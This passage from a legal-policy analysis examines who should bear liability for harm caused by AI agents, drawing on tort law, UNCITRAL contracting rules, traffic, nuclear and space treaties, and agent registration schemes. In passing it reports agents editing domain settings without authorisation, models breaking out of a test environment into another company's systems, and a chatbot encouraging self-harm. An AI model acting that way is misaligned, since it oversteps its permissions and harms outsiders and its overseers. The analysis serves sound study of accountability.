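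People apparently put the most blame on whoever chose the harmful method, whether that was the user or the AI. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) described an AI system that hacked bank accounts and asked participants to rate blame from 0 to 100. When the user had ordered the hacking, the user got 87 and the AI 47. When the user had only asked for money and the AI chose to hack, the user got 50 and the AI 74. AI agents often choose the method themselves but can't pay damages, so someone else has to be held responsible.

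Carro and Lagnado also found that adding a developer to the story made participants see the user as less of a cause, while the AI's rating stayed about the same. Nguyen and colleagues did not include a separate developer. If they had, some of the blame assigned to victims and users might have gone to the developer instead.

None of the four texts requires courts to blame the user. But calling AI a tool without naming the developer encourages people to blame whoever was using it, as they would blame the person holding a hammer that broke a window. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of deployed agents, reports that people often implicitly treat an agent's owner as responsible. It finds no clear answer to whether responsibility should fall on the owner, the user who triggered the act or the organisation that deployed the agent.

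### The argument that agents are no longer tools

Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, calls an AI agent an "actor in society" and not a mere tool. His example is an agent that hires people through online job platforms to carry out parts of a crime. If the user gave the agent a lawful goal and the hired people don't know they are helping to commit a crime, none of them has criminal intent. The agent can't legally have criminal intent either, so there might be no one to hold criminally responsible for a serious crime.

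In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) find a similar problem in civil law. Tort law, which governs compensation for wrongs, is designed for either a simple tool under someone's control or a person responsible for her own actions, and an agent is neither. Suppose a user asks for a report on market trends, and the agent launches further agents that copy protected material on a huge scale. The user's request was too general to count as an act of copying, and the user had no practical way to supervise the agents. The developer can argue that its product has many lawful uses. Mukherjee and Chang conclude that the agent's autonomy protects everyone involved from liability.

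Both papers reject the tool framing as a description of AI but keep it as a principle for assigning responsibility. Krook wants to make users, hired workers and developers liable, and finds it unsatisfying to hold the agent itself responsible. Mukherjee and Chang want courts to examine how an agent works as evidence about the people behind it. Courts would use whether the agent pursued a goal as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict consequences as a proxy for foresight, and its safeguards as a proxy for the care that someone took. Mukherjee and Chang expressly reject legal personality for AI.

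Their complaint is therefore about the legal tests that connect a person to an act. It is strongest where the law requires intent or a deliberate act, as in much of criminal law and parts of copyright law. It is weaker in negligence. Krook repeats Matthias's claim that a developer can't be responsible for what it can't predict, but a negligence claimant usually has to show only that the *kind* of event was foreseeable, as it was in the incidents of 2026.

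### The case for calling AI a tool

*AI is not an agent* (Margaryan, 2025), an essay for the Oxford Internet Institute, defends the tool framing. It responds to the historian Yuval Harari, who had said on television that AI is an agent because it can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. Margaryan distinguishes between talking about AI as a competitor, as a collaborator and as a tool. She argues that calling it a competitor transfers agency from people to machines, or more precisely to those who design and control the machines. Calling it a collaborator treats people and machines as equals, though machines can't bear moral responsibility. In her view, only the word "tool" keeps people in charge.

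She defines an agent as something that acts with forethought and intention and can regulate and reflect on its own conduct. Today's AI systems can fall short of this definition and still be agents in the engineers' sense, since they plan steps and carry them out. Harari and Margaryan may therefore disagree less about what these systems do than about what to call it.

Part of her case is that AI "should remain firmly under human control", which is a good aim for a law but does not describe an agent that has just broken out of a test environment. Her picture of a person at the helm also puts responsibility on whoever is using the system, even though with an agent that person may have typed only one sentence.

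Her strongest point is that talk of machine agency hides the people who design the machines. Salvaggio makes a similar complaint about official definitions. Several experiments are relevant to this concern, but their results are mixed.

Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, gave 122 students a story about "Dr. A.I.", a medical chatbot whose bad advice put people in hospital. One version made the chatbot the subject of active verbs, and the other described it as something the company had built. In a statistical model that also accounted for experience with AI, the agent wording lowered the responsibility that students assigned to the company. But the raw average was slightly higher with the agent wording (72 out of 100) than with the tool wording (69). This study alone therefore gives a drafter little to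 rely on.

Related work more clearly supports Margaryan's view. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* reports that people who see a mind in an AI system blame the system more and the company less. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* describes an experiment in which participants gave an AI system more responsibility when researchers presented it as an artist than when they presented it as an artist's tool. However, Nguyen and colleagues found almost no link between how much of a mind participants saw in the AI systems they used every day and how much fault they assigned to the AI in the cases.

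On balance, the worry is a good reason to avoid describing AI systems as responsible actors in a legal text, but a weak reason to call them tools. A clause that begins "the developer shall" does more than either label to stop a company from blaming its AI system, because it places the duty on the developer without mentioning the system.

### Yao's three types of interaction

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) sorts each harmful step by how the person's plan related to what the system did, instead of choosing one label for every case. It then borrows a rule from US law on how people work together.

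| Type | Example | Rule | Who is likely to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use: the person controls each step | A search engine | Ordinary law on defective products and missing warnings | The maker, if the tool was defective |
| Collaborative planning: the person sets the goal and the agent chooses the means | An agent told to arrange a speaking slot at Davos agreed to a sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs | The test for independent contractors, which asks who controlled the means | The developer or deployer, unless the user knowingly approved the means |
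| Collaborative planning: the AI advises and the person acts | Lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented | Professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation | The professional if the system disclosed its uncertainty, otherwise possibly the developer |
| Autonomous drift: the system replaces the person's goal | A companion chatbot began to encourage self-harm | The rule for employees who abandon their work for their own purposes, together with strict product liability | The developer |

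To classify a step, a court would use the agent's log to answer four questions. Had a person set an overall goal? Did a chain of sub-goals connect that goal to the harmful step? Was the step within the agent's permissions? Did the agent do something risky, such as an irreversible act or one that affected outsiders, without asking for confirmation?

The office manager gave the invoice agent a goal, and the agent edited the domain settings to reach it. Under Yao's test, this is therefore collaborative planning, even though nobody had authorised the step. The office manager would probably owe nothing, since she did not choose the means. The break-in at Hugging Face also looks like collaborative planning, because the models were trying to get solutions to the exercises that OpenAI had set. Drift may be rarer among agents with a definite task than the headlines suggest.

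The main merit of Yao's approach is that it resists the tendency to place responsibility on the user. It also deals with missing evidence. A company that controlled the logging and kept poor records would face an inference that the design was defective, and it might have to prove that it wasn't responsible. That would help a claimant such as the flat applicant, who can't see the logs.

The borrowed rules give a better explanation of why the user should not pay than of who should pay instead. An independent contractor normally pays for the damage he does, and so does an employee who goes off on business of his own. An AI system can't pay, so Yao assigns liability to the companies that built or deployed it, a step that needs a separate justification. Product liability provides one for drift. For collaborative planning, Yao names "the developer or deployer" without choosing between them, so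 the shipping firm and the model's developer would still have to dispute which of them pays.

Parties would also litigate over the border between the types. Developers are strictly liable for drift, so they will describe the user's goal as broadly as possible to make every step look like a means to it. For example, if a companion chatbot's goal is "keep the user engaged", much of what it does counts as a means to that goal.

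Under Yao's rules, a user who knowingly switches an agent to autonomous mode after a specific warning may still bear part of the loss. Yao denies that a general setting can authorise everything, so permission to send replies would not cover sending defamatory ones. Yao also concedes that people may get used to clicking through confirmations, in which case their consent would prove little. The rules come from US tort law, and nobody has yet tested them against court decisions.

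### Judging the three senses separately

The *descriptive* sense, that an AI system has only the objectives people give it, is an unreliable basis for a legal rule because it is roughly true of overall goals but often untrue of the steps that cause the damage. It puts responsibility in the wrong place only if a clause depends on it. For example, if a clause made operators responsible only for goals they had assigned, victims would bear the loss from any other step the system took.

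The *normative* sense, that only people, companies and states should answer for harm, survives the criticism well. Matthias doesn't refute it, because a careful developer can owe compensation without deserving blame. Krook, Mukherjee and Chang, and Yao all keep it. Its weakness is that it rules out the AI but doesn't settle which person, company or state should answer. The mock jurors were told to rule out the AI, and in some verdicts they shifted its share to the victim or the user. The four texts leave the choice to national law, which may also put the loss on the victim or the user.

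The *instrumental* sense, that AI is a means to ends such as development, doesn't assign responsibility to anyone. It can still distort the choice of who bears it if governments count the cost of liability to companies but ignore the cost of harm to everyone else. In the example, moving liability from the user to the developer raises the developer's costs from nothing to €15,000 a year, which a ministry for industry might call a burden on innovation. But the user's costs fall by €19,000, so the developer could recover its full cost through a higher price and still leave the user better off. The ministry's objection is stronger when nobody can estimate the risk, because a developer that can't price its liability may withdraw a useful product and deprive people of its benefits. A government that makes this argument should have to show that the lost benefits are larger than the harm the rule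 would prevent.

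## Drafting option: assign the agent's acts to a person by rule

A drafter who rules out the AI system as a responsible party must still choose among people, companies and states. The most direct way is to write a rule that makes the choice in advance. For decades, international law has had rules for machines that act unsupervised and for activities too dangerous to leave to ordinary fault rules, and none of them makes the machine a legal person. In a paper that the law firm Jones Walker summarises, Gervais and Nay explain that attribution "can operate without status", so the law can assign an AI system's conduct to someone without first deciding the system's legal status.

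The existing rules serve different purposes. Contract rules determine who is bound by a machine's message, a traffic rule determines whether a car may drive without a human driver, and liability treaties determine who pays for an accident. A drafter who uses one of them for agents has to check which purpose it serves.

### Contracts that machines make

#### The 2005 convention

A contract traditionally requires two parties to agree, so some lawyers doubted that one existed when one computer sent an order and another accepted it. UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on international trade law, addressed this doubt in the 2005 Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts, which has been in force since 2013 and has 21 parties. Under Article 12, a contract formed by an "automated message system" cannot be denied validity "on the sole ground" that no person reviewed or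 intervened in each step.

Article 12 makes the contract valid but does not specify whose contract it is. The secretariat's draft explanatory note, in UNCITRAL's *Legal aspects of electronic commerce* (2006), does so by treating a computer's message as "originating" from the legal entity on whose behalf the computer operates. The note warns against reading Article 12 as giving computers rights and obligations. It also rejects the comparison with a human sales agent, because the law of agency can limit an employer's liability when the agent misbehaves, and UNCITRAL did not want that limit to apply to software.

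The note already acknowledged that attribution rested on the assumption that a system acts only within its preset programming, and that future computers might learn from experience and devise new instructions. It did not propose a different rule for such computers. For errors that nobody could reasonably have anticipated, it suggested that responsibility might depend on how much control a party had over the software, and left the matter to the courts.

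Article 14 allocates risk in a way that would suit agents. If a person mistypes an order and the other side's automated system gives her no chance to correct it, she can withdraw the mistaken part, provided she gives notice promptly and has not benefited from the goods. The risk therefore falls on the party that could have added a confirmation screen. A clause for agents could similarly make an operator bear the loss when its agent takes an irreversible step without asking anyone.

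The convention covers only international business. UNCITRAL lists contracts for personal, family or household purposes among the exclusions, so a shopper whose agent buys the wrong sofa has to rely on other law.

#### The 2024 Model Law

UNCITRAL adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, and the General Assembly recommended it to all states that December. The Model Law is a template that binds nobody until a parliament enacts it. In the accompanying guide, UNCITRAL (2025) describes automated systems as "tools with no independent will or legal personality", using a word that is missing from the definitions in the four AI texts. The drafters avoided "autonomous" and "decision" in the law itself, in case either word implied that a machine has a will.

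The same guide accepts that AI systems pursue predefined objectives, instead of only performing predefined actions, and that unpredictability is what sets them apart. The attribution rule in Article 7 works despite this, and it would work just as well if the systems did have wills of their own:

1. Between the parties to a contract, a procedure they have agreed on decides whose action it was.
2. Otherwise the action belongs to "the person who uses the system for that purpose".
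3. Nobody can escape attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected.
4. Other law decides what legal consequences follow.

Suppose that, instead of changing the domain settings, the invoice agent signs the shipping firm up for a commercial mail service at €9,000 a year. If the two companies have no agreed procedure, the mail company has to show who used the agent. Under the guide, this is the person with the strongest link to the action, based on factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. Here that person is the shipping firm, because the office manager typed the instruction on its behalf and the model's developer had nothing to do with the purchase.

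The rule assigns the agent's acts to the firm because a business that uses an automated system in trade should bear the risk of its output. This is fair to the mail company, which can see the order but not the agent's instructions or permissions. But the firm could reply that it used the agent to deliver invoices, not to buy services, and so did not use it "for that purpose". The guide weakens this reply by providing that the firm need not know about the agent's individual operations. A drafter could rule it out by attributing an agent's acts to whoever runs the agent, whatever the purpose.

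Parties can also settle attribution between themselves, as the first rule encourages. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner are drafting standard terms for this at the European Law Institute (*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, 2026). The institute has not yet adopted them, but in 2025 it adopted separate model rules for digital assistants that make consumer contracts.

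The Model Law binds the shipping firm to the mail company but leaves open whether the firm can recover its €9,000 from the developer. UNCITRAL recognised that businesses now use systems that others design and operate, and have limited control over them. It decided not to regulate the relationship between these businesses and their suppliers, so the firm depends on its contract with the developer.

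#### Unexpected actions

Article 8 lets the firm out of some deals. It is optional because some negotiators thought existing law on mistakes was enough. The other party cannot rely on an agent's action if the firm could not reasonably have expected the action and the other party knew, or should have known, that the firm did not expect it. Three hypothetical purchases show how these two conditions work together.

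| What the agent buys | Could the firm have expected it? | Should the seller have known? | Is the firm bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mail service at the list price | Perhaps | No | Yes |
| 11,000 mailboxes, from a seller that knows the firm has 40 staff | No | Yes | No |
| 11,000 mailboxes, from a seller that knows nothing about the firm | No | No | Yes |

Holding the firm to the third purchase is harsh, but otherwise the loss falls on a seller who had no reason to doubt the order.

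The first condition may become harder to meet as more incidents become public. A firm could not have expected an order for 11,000 mailboxes, but it may well have been able to expect that its agent would buy something absurd sooner or later. If a court applied the test to that general risk, Article 8 might protect hardly anyone, so a drafter should specify that the test concerns the particular action.

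The second condition raises a different problem when the seller also uses an agent, because no person at the seller saw the order. UNCITRAL considered a separate rule on a party's state of mind, and one suggestion was to infer it from how the party had programmed and deployed the system. UNCITRAL left the matter to judges, but the words "could reasonably be expected to have known" help the firm. A seller should not be better off because its software never compares an order with the customer's history.

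#### Outside contracts

The Model Law applies only to forming and performing contracts, and most of the harm in the earlier examples fell on people who had no contract with whoever ran the agent. UNCITRAL suggests that its principles may still guide other areas of law. The best candidate is Article 10, under which a party does not escape the legal consequences of breaking a rule merely because it used an automated system. According to the guide, the article extends to laws on personal data and AI governance.

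Article 10 removes an excuse but does not create a duty. UNCITRAL considered requiring operators to ensure that their systems comply with the law, but dropped the requirement because an operator may not be a party to the contract. Where national law requires it, the flat applicant must still prove that someone was careless before she can recover anything for the intrusion into her medical records.

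Extending Article 7 to such cases would help her less than it seems. A party to whom a contractual acceptance is attributed is normally bound by it, but if the law attributed the entry into the clinic's records to the Norwegian operator, a court would still have to decide whether the operator was at fault and what it owed. UNCITRAL treats attribution as preliminary to liability. If prosecutors could rely on the extension, a company might also face charges for a break-in that none of its staff intended, so a drafter should limit the rule to civil liability.

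Courts can sometimes attribute an AI system's acts to a person without a statute. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) discusses a German ruling that Google is liable for false statements in its AI search summaries. The court regarded the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities" and rejected the defence that users could check them. Attribution was fairly easy here because publishing the false statement was itself the wrongful act. When an agent edits its own operator's domain settings, the act is lawful and the damage comes later, so identifying whose act it was is not enough to establish liability.

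### Road traffic without a driver

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. *New Technologies and Old Treaties* describes a reading under which only a human who can steer, brake and accelerate counts as a driver. Under that reading, a country that allowed driverless cars would break the treaty. A few willing countries could not solve the problem by making a new treaty among themselves, because they would still owe the old duty to the other parties. The parties therefore amended the convention. United Nations records show that the proposed amendment was circulated in January 2021 and accepted a year later. It has been in force since July 2022.

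Under the new Article 34 *bis*, a vehicle counts as having a driver whenever an automated driving system is in control and complies with the technical regulations for vehicles and domestic legislation on how they operate. The UK government (2021) explained to Parliament that the article works by "deeming". The law treats the requirement for a driver as met, without anyone having to believe that the software is a driver, so that the rest of the treaty can stay as it was.

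The accompanying definitions are narrow. In the proposal by UNECE (2020), the UN's economic commission for Europe, an automated driving system exercises "dynamic control", which covers real-time tasks such as steering, watching the road and planning manoeuvres, but not choosing the destination. Similarly, the office manager set the goal and the agent worked out the steps.

For agents, the technique could help with human oversight, which several texts require without specifying how much is enough. A law could deem a human-approval requirement satisfied as long as the agent has passed specified tests and stays within listed permissions. An inspector could then check whether the operator meets those conditions.

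The main danger in copying Article 34 *bis* is that it removes the human without naming a replacement, which the convention leaves to each country. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a company to take responsibility for how an authorised vehicle drives itself, and protects the person in the seat from prosecution for most of what the vehicle does. An earlier British statute requires the insurer to compensate victims of a crash caused by a self-driving vehicle, and lets it recover the money from whoever was at fault. Without laws like these, a deeming clause would make it lawful to run an agent unsupervised without establishing who must compensate its victims.

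A deeming clause also needs standards to refer to. Regulators have tested cars' brakes and steering for generations, but Nannini and colleagues reported in April 2026 that the European Commission's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents and that most of the relevant EU standards were still working drafts. Standards for agents are also harder to write, because an agent with a web browser and a password can do almost anything an office worker can, whereas a car on a motorway can make only a limited number of manoeuvres.

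The last difficulty is that an agent can act in several countries almost at once. Article 34 *bis* has effect only in the territory of the country whose rules the system meets, which works because a car is in one country at a time. The letting agency's agent could read a file in one country, query a server in another and enter a clinic's records in a third, all within a minute. A deeming clause for agents would need mutual recognition of tests, or would have to apply the rules of every country whose systems the agent can reach.

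### Making one party pay without proof of fault

Liability treaties name the party that must pay for harm without deciding whose act caused it. The EU has done something similar for defective products, and the law professor Gabriel Weil wants the United States to do so for advanced AI. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), he argues that current US law is defective mainly because victims have to prove negligence and courts can seldom award punitive damages, which are paid on top of compensation. He recommends strict liability, wider punitive damages and compulsory insurance.

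| Rule | Who pays | What the victim must show | Cap | Compulsory insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage, 1963 | The operator of the nuclear installation, and nobody else | That a nuclear incident caused the damage | Each state may set one, above a minimum | Yes |
| Space Liability Convention, 1972 | The launching state | Causation, plus fault if the damage happened in space | None | None |
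| EU Product Liability Directive, 2024 | The manufacturer, the maker of a defective component or, for foreign products, the importer | A defect and causation | None | None |
| Weil's 2024 proposals | The AI company | Causation, without negligence | None, with punitive damages on top | Yes, for training and deployment |

#### Nuclear operators

After a reactor accident, victims would struggle to find out whether the designer, the builder or the operator had made the mistake. A single accident could also bankrupt a supplier that had sold one valve. The nuclear convention solves both problems by channelling all liability to the operator, which holds the licence and can buy one insurance policy to cover everything. Victims normally sue in the country where the accident happened.

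Such a rule would greatly help the flat applicant, who would have one company to sue instead of four, and a court to sue it in. But "operator" means something very different for agents. The world has a few hundred nuclear power reactors, each with a licensed operator, while an agent's operator may be a freelancer with no savings. Leading developers resemble nuclear operators more closely, because they are few and relatively rich, and they know the technology.

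Research ICT Africa proposes making service providers liable because they are often best placed to pay compensation. That is a good reason for making a company pay first, but the company with the most money is not always the one that could have prevented the harm most cheaply. The nuclear convention is a poor model here because it generally lets the operator recover from others only if a contract provides for it or if someone caused the damage on purpose. If developers were liable for agents on those terms, a shipping firm that left passwords in shared files would have no financial reason to secure them. A drafter could keep the convention's single defendant but add a right to recover from any other company that was careless.

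The nuclear industry got the cap in return for strict liability. The 1963 convention let states limit an operator's liability to as little as five million US dollars per incident. A 1997 protocol raised the minimum to 300 million special drawing rights (roughly 400 million dollars). The operator must insure itself up to the cap, and the state makes up any shortfall in the insurance. Japan belonged to none of the nuclear liability treaties when the Fukushima reactors failed in 2011, and its law set no cap. The plant's owner has since paid out more than ten trillion yen, over 100 times the protocol's minimum.

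#### Launching states

Under the 1972 space convention, a launching state is "absolutely liable" for damage that its space object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight. The victims have not agreed to the risk and cannot show what went wrong in orbit. In 1978 a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada. Canada claimed about six million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union paid three million in 1981 without admitting liability.

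The space convention also makes states liable for private launches. A similar rule for agents would close a gap in the law on state responsibility. If a private bank's agent shuts down a neighbouring country's electoral server, the bank's state is currently liable only if it breached its own duty of care. Under the new rule, the neighbour could claim compensation directly from that state, which could then seek to recover the money from the bank.

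Governments are unlikely to accept the kind of liability for agents that they accept for rocket launches. Launches are rare and visible, and the state can refuse permission for them, whereas anyone can start an agent at home. It is also unclear what would count as launching an agent, because a company may train a model in one country, release it from another and have customers in fifty. If training counted, most of the liability would fall on the few countries with leading developers, and those countries could decline to sign.

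Under the space convention, when one satellite damages another in orbit, the launching state pays only if it was at fault, since both sides chose to operate there. This rule would carry over well to agents. A text could impose strict liability for harm to outsiders, such as the flat applicant, and keep a fault rule between companies whose agents deal with each other.

#### The EU's new product liability directive

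The new directive replaces one from 1985, which left it uncertain whether software was a product. Software now counts, including AI systems and cloud software, if it comes onto the market after 9 December 2026. Nannini and colleagues include the directive among the laws that apply to companies providing agents. The directive makes the manufacturer liable because it designs the product and can spread the cost of accidents over all its customers. The developer of a model inside someone else's agent can be liable as the maker of a component.

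Liability is strict, but the victim must still prove that the product was defective, meaning that it did not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. It is an open question whether an agent that takes one disastrous step in 50,000 tasks is defective. Under the directive, a court can order the company to disclose the evidence it has, and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely. In most member states, the company can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. After the incidents of 2026, that argument will be hard to make about agents that work around restrictions.

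The directive's main limit is the kind of harm it covers. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data not used professionally. A family could claim if an agent wiped its photo archive. The freight customer could not, because she runs a business and lost only money. The flat applicant lost her privacy and a home, but neither loss is enough by itself to support a claim. A drafter who copies the directive for agents should therefore rewrite the list of damage first.

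Product liability also does not cover some models. Ramakrishnan discusses internal deployment and open-source release among its limits. The EU directive exempts open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, and it does not apply to a model that a company tests in a laboratory abroad and never puts on the EU market.

#### Weil's proposals

In October 2026, Weil proposed three changes to US law to make AI companies answer for "the conduct of their systems and catastrophic risks". Strict liability, the first of his proposals from 2024, has gained support since the Hugging Face break-in. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that US courts already have a suitable doctrine, the one for ultrahazardous activities, because advanced AI creates a risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove. Noema's *Your AI Breaks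 It You Buy It* similarly compares AI to keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite.

The comparison suits a company that trains and tests a model able to break into other companies' systems, but it is weak for an agent that sends invoices. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) recommends strict liability for only some AI harms, compulsory insurance for certain applications, and lighter rules for technologies that prove safer than what they replace, as self-driving cars may.

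Weil argues for punitive damages because every other liability rule is limited by what a company can pay. Suppose an AI company could pay at most €1 billion before going bankrupt. If its agents caused a catastrophe costing €100 billion, victims would go without €99 billion, and the company would have no financial reason to prevent that part of the loss. If 10,000 minor incidents of the same kind occur for every catastrophe, courts could add €9.9 million in punitive damages to the compensation in each minor case. The company would then face the full expected cost while it could still pay.

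The sum depends entirely on how many minor incidents occur for every catastrophe, which nobody knows. If the number is 100,000, the right addition is €990,000, and a jury has no way of choosing between the two sums. LawAI, a research institute, acknowledges doubts about whether the calculation is practical, but argues that punitive damages exist to correct weak deterrence and that state courts already have the power to use them this way. The idea is less promising for an international text, because many countries outside the common-law world do not award punitive damages. A regulator could use the same reasoning to set fines for near misses.

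### The objections about cost and innovation

Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, argues that liability rules that differ from state to state would stifle innovation in the United States and disadvantage smaller developers. He also thinks the norms for AI are too new for courts to rely on existing tort law. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil 2025) is a reply to him. Frazier's complaint about differing rules is an argument for agreeing on one, which is what an international text is for. His point about new norms counts mainly against negligence, which, unlike strict liability, requires a court to decide what a careful developer would have done.

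Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* warns that tort liability could bring the dynamism of American software "to a dramatic halt". Software companies have long been hard to sue, partly because most tort law concerns physical harm and partly because nobody has settled what reasonable care in programming is. That protection probably helped the industry grow. But agents now log in to other people's systems and move money, so past growth is weak evidence of how much the same protection would harm outsiders now.

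The objection is strongest where insurance is compulsory. Insurers have few past claims for pricing an agent's risks, so they may charge too much or refuse cover, and a refusal would amount to a ban. A large developer could set money aside instead, but a start-up could not. A cap on liability makes the risk easier to insure, but it also removes the developer's financial reason to prevent harm above the cap. Shipping treaties reduce this problem by lifting the cap for an owner who acts recklessly, knowing that the loss will probably result. A text on agents could do the same for a developer that ignores its own test results.

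A drafter can also keep the cost down by requiring insurance only for agents that can spend money or change other people's systems. A freelancer whose agent drafts letters for her to read and send would not need a policy, but a company whose agent can get into a clinic's records would.

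## Drafting option: give the agent duties or a legal status

A liability rule helps a victim only if she can find out whose agent did the damage. Hugging Face found out after five days, because OpenAI came forward. Partly for this reason, some writers want rules about the agent itself. Their proposals include giving the agent a registration number, building legal duties into it, and making it a legal person. UNESCO's rule that responsibility stays with people and existing legal entities allows the first two but not the third.

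### Tying each agent to a registered person

In an essay for AI Frontiers, Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu propose an identification system that links an agent's actions to a registered record of the agent and of its principal, the person or company it acts for. They worry about attackers who cover their tracks and AI systems that might run on poorly monitored servers with no human principal.

Under such a system, the Norwegian operator in the flat applicant's case would register its agent and receive a number, which the agent would send whenever it connected to another system. The clinic would find the number in its logs, report the intrusion and learn the operator's name from the registry. Without the number, the clinic might know only that some program had read a patient's file. To protect users' privacy, the registry could release names only after someone reports an incident.

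The number has to lead to someone who is legally responsible, and current technical standards don't ensure that. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) explain in *Law at the Speed of AI* that these standards can show that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted that authority. Their design registers agents as legal objects tied to one or more identified people or companies. Delegation is a further problem because, according to *AI Identity* (2026), no technical standard covers the whole process of handing authority from one party to another. A drafter can partly close this gap by requiring any agent started by another agent to carry the same registration.

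In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach (2026) adds a financial guarantee to the register. His basic level gives an agent a number, and the next level adds legal protections that reward operators for joining. The top level requires a surety bond to pay claims. If the invoice agent had a €50,000 bond, the freight customer could recover her €30,000 from it even though the agent owned nothing. Werbach expects the scheme to support an insurance market without government mandates. But operators with the riskiest agents have the least reason to volunteer, so a text meant to protect outsiders should make the bond compulsory for agents with dangerous permissions.

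Registration helps least with an agent that has escaped. OpenAI meant its models to stay inside a test environment, so it would have had no reason to give them registration numbers for use on the internet. A website can turn away unregistered agents, but an agent that gets in through a software flaw bypasses that check. It would help to register the most advanced models as well, another scheme that *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) reviews. If that register included unreleased models, investigators would at least have a short list of companies to ask.

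Identification is compatible with UNESCO's rule and makes it easier to apply, since a court can't hold a person responsible until someone has identified her.

### Building legal duties into the agent

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that in high-stakes settings developers should design agents to refuse illegal actions, even when their principals order them. The alternative is an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever doing so serves its principal and is worth the risk. The paper is most concerned about agents that do the work of government officials, because immunity often protects officials and the state from lawsuits, so the threat of damages does little to deter lawbreaking. Under its proposal, anyone who wanted to deploy an agent in such settings would first have to show that it follows the law.

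The proposal would also make the agent a "legal actor", which has duties but need not have rights, and so is not a legal person. In reply to the objection that AI systems are only tools, O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a knife that could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder, and could retract its blade. We normally blame the attacker for a stabbing, but they argue that it would be reasonable to require this knife to retract. The example is a good argument for such a requirement, but a court could enforce it only against a person, such as the manufacturer. A clause that begins "developers shall design agents to refuse" would have much the same effect without giving the agent any duties.

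Duties for the agent may still be useful as a standard of correct behaviour, which a definition of AI that leaves out objectives does not provide. Many offences require intent or knowledge, and it is disputed whether an agent can have either. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a separate code for agents could leave out the mental element. An agent that made a false statement to obtain someone's money would then breach the code whatever it "knew", and the law could hold its developer or operator responsible for the breach.

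Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, points to a precedent in Spanish law, which recognises some entities that have no legal personality. For example, an estate that no heir has yet accepted can owe tax. An estate has assets and usually heirs who will take it over, but an agent has neither, so the precedent helps a victim only if the law also names someone who must pay.

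O'Keefe and colleagues want developers and users to remain accountable. A company might still argue that its agent had passed every test and then broke the law on its own, so the text should state that an agent's duties do not reduce anyone else's liability. With that clause, giving an agent duties is compatible with UNESCO's rule.

### Agents that follow a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) applies the idea to states. A government's AI agents would carry out its instructions except where that would breach a named treaty. Other governments could then rely on the agents' design and conduct fewer intrusive inspections. This proposal is legally more modest than law-following AI because the treaty would bind only states. Its text would serve as a design constraint on the agents, like the written principles that AI companies already use to train their models.

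Suppose two neighbouring states agree that their agents will not disable computers that the other state uses to run elections. One state's defensive agent then traces an attack to a server across the border. In the version that Maas and Olasunkanmi describe, the agent would reason in writing before it acted:

1. It notices a possible problem, because it is planning to shut down a foreign server.
2. It finds the relevant clause and considers whether "run elections" includes registering voters months before a vote.
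3. If the text is unclear, it looks at other rules or at decisions of the treaty's tribunal, and ranks the possible readings.
4. It estimates the chance that the shutdown would be a breach, say 30%, and compares this with the risk that the treaty accepts, say 5%.
5. Since 30% is too high, it refuses and suggests something else, such as blocking the attack at its own end.

The procedure works only if the agent correctly identifies what the server is for. If it mistakes the electoral commission's server for a criminal's, it will reach the wrong result even if the rest of its reasoning is correct. The two states could give each other's agents a list of protected servers, but anyone who stole the list would know which servers to attack.

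#### Writing the treaty

Much of the treaty would look familiar, with definitions, obligations and rules on withdrawal, but it could be far longer than usual because agents can search long documents quickly. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest separate rules for particular military bases or undersea cables, answers to loopholes that the drafters foresee, and rules that take effect only if a certain technology appears. They concede that governments may not agree on so much detail, and that a longer text can create more contradictions.

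Two clauses deserve special care. The first should explain the treaty's purpose, because an agent that sees only a list of prohibitions may find a way around them. The second should name the agents that the treaty covers, because a sophisticated agent might otherwise reason that treaties bind only states and so do not apply to it.

States could also adopt a non-binding text that their agents would treat as binding. The states themselves would have no legal obligations to each other under it. A government unwilling to ratify a treaty might accept this, but if its agents failed to follow the text, other states could not claim a legal breach of it.

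#### Interpreting it

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the usual rules for interpreting treaties. An interpreter starts with the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose, and also considers how the parties have since applied the treaty and other relevant international law. Language models can already do some of this work. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite an experiment in which researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in a leading moot court competition in 2025. Judges gave the arguments average to superior scores, but found the legal analysis weaker than the organisation.

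An agent that looks online for evidence of how states apply a treaty can also be deceived. Maas and Olasunkanmi describe a pro-Russian network that published as many as 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence language models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least 33% of the time. A government could use the same method to plant false evidence of state practice, so the parties should keep an authenticated record and have their agents rely only on that.

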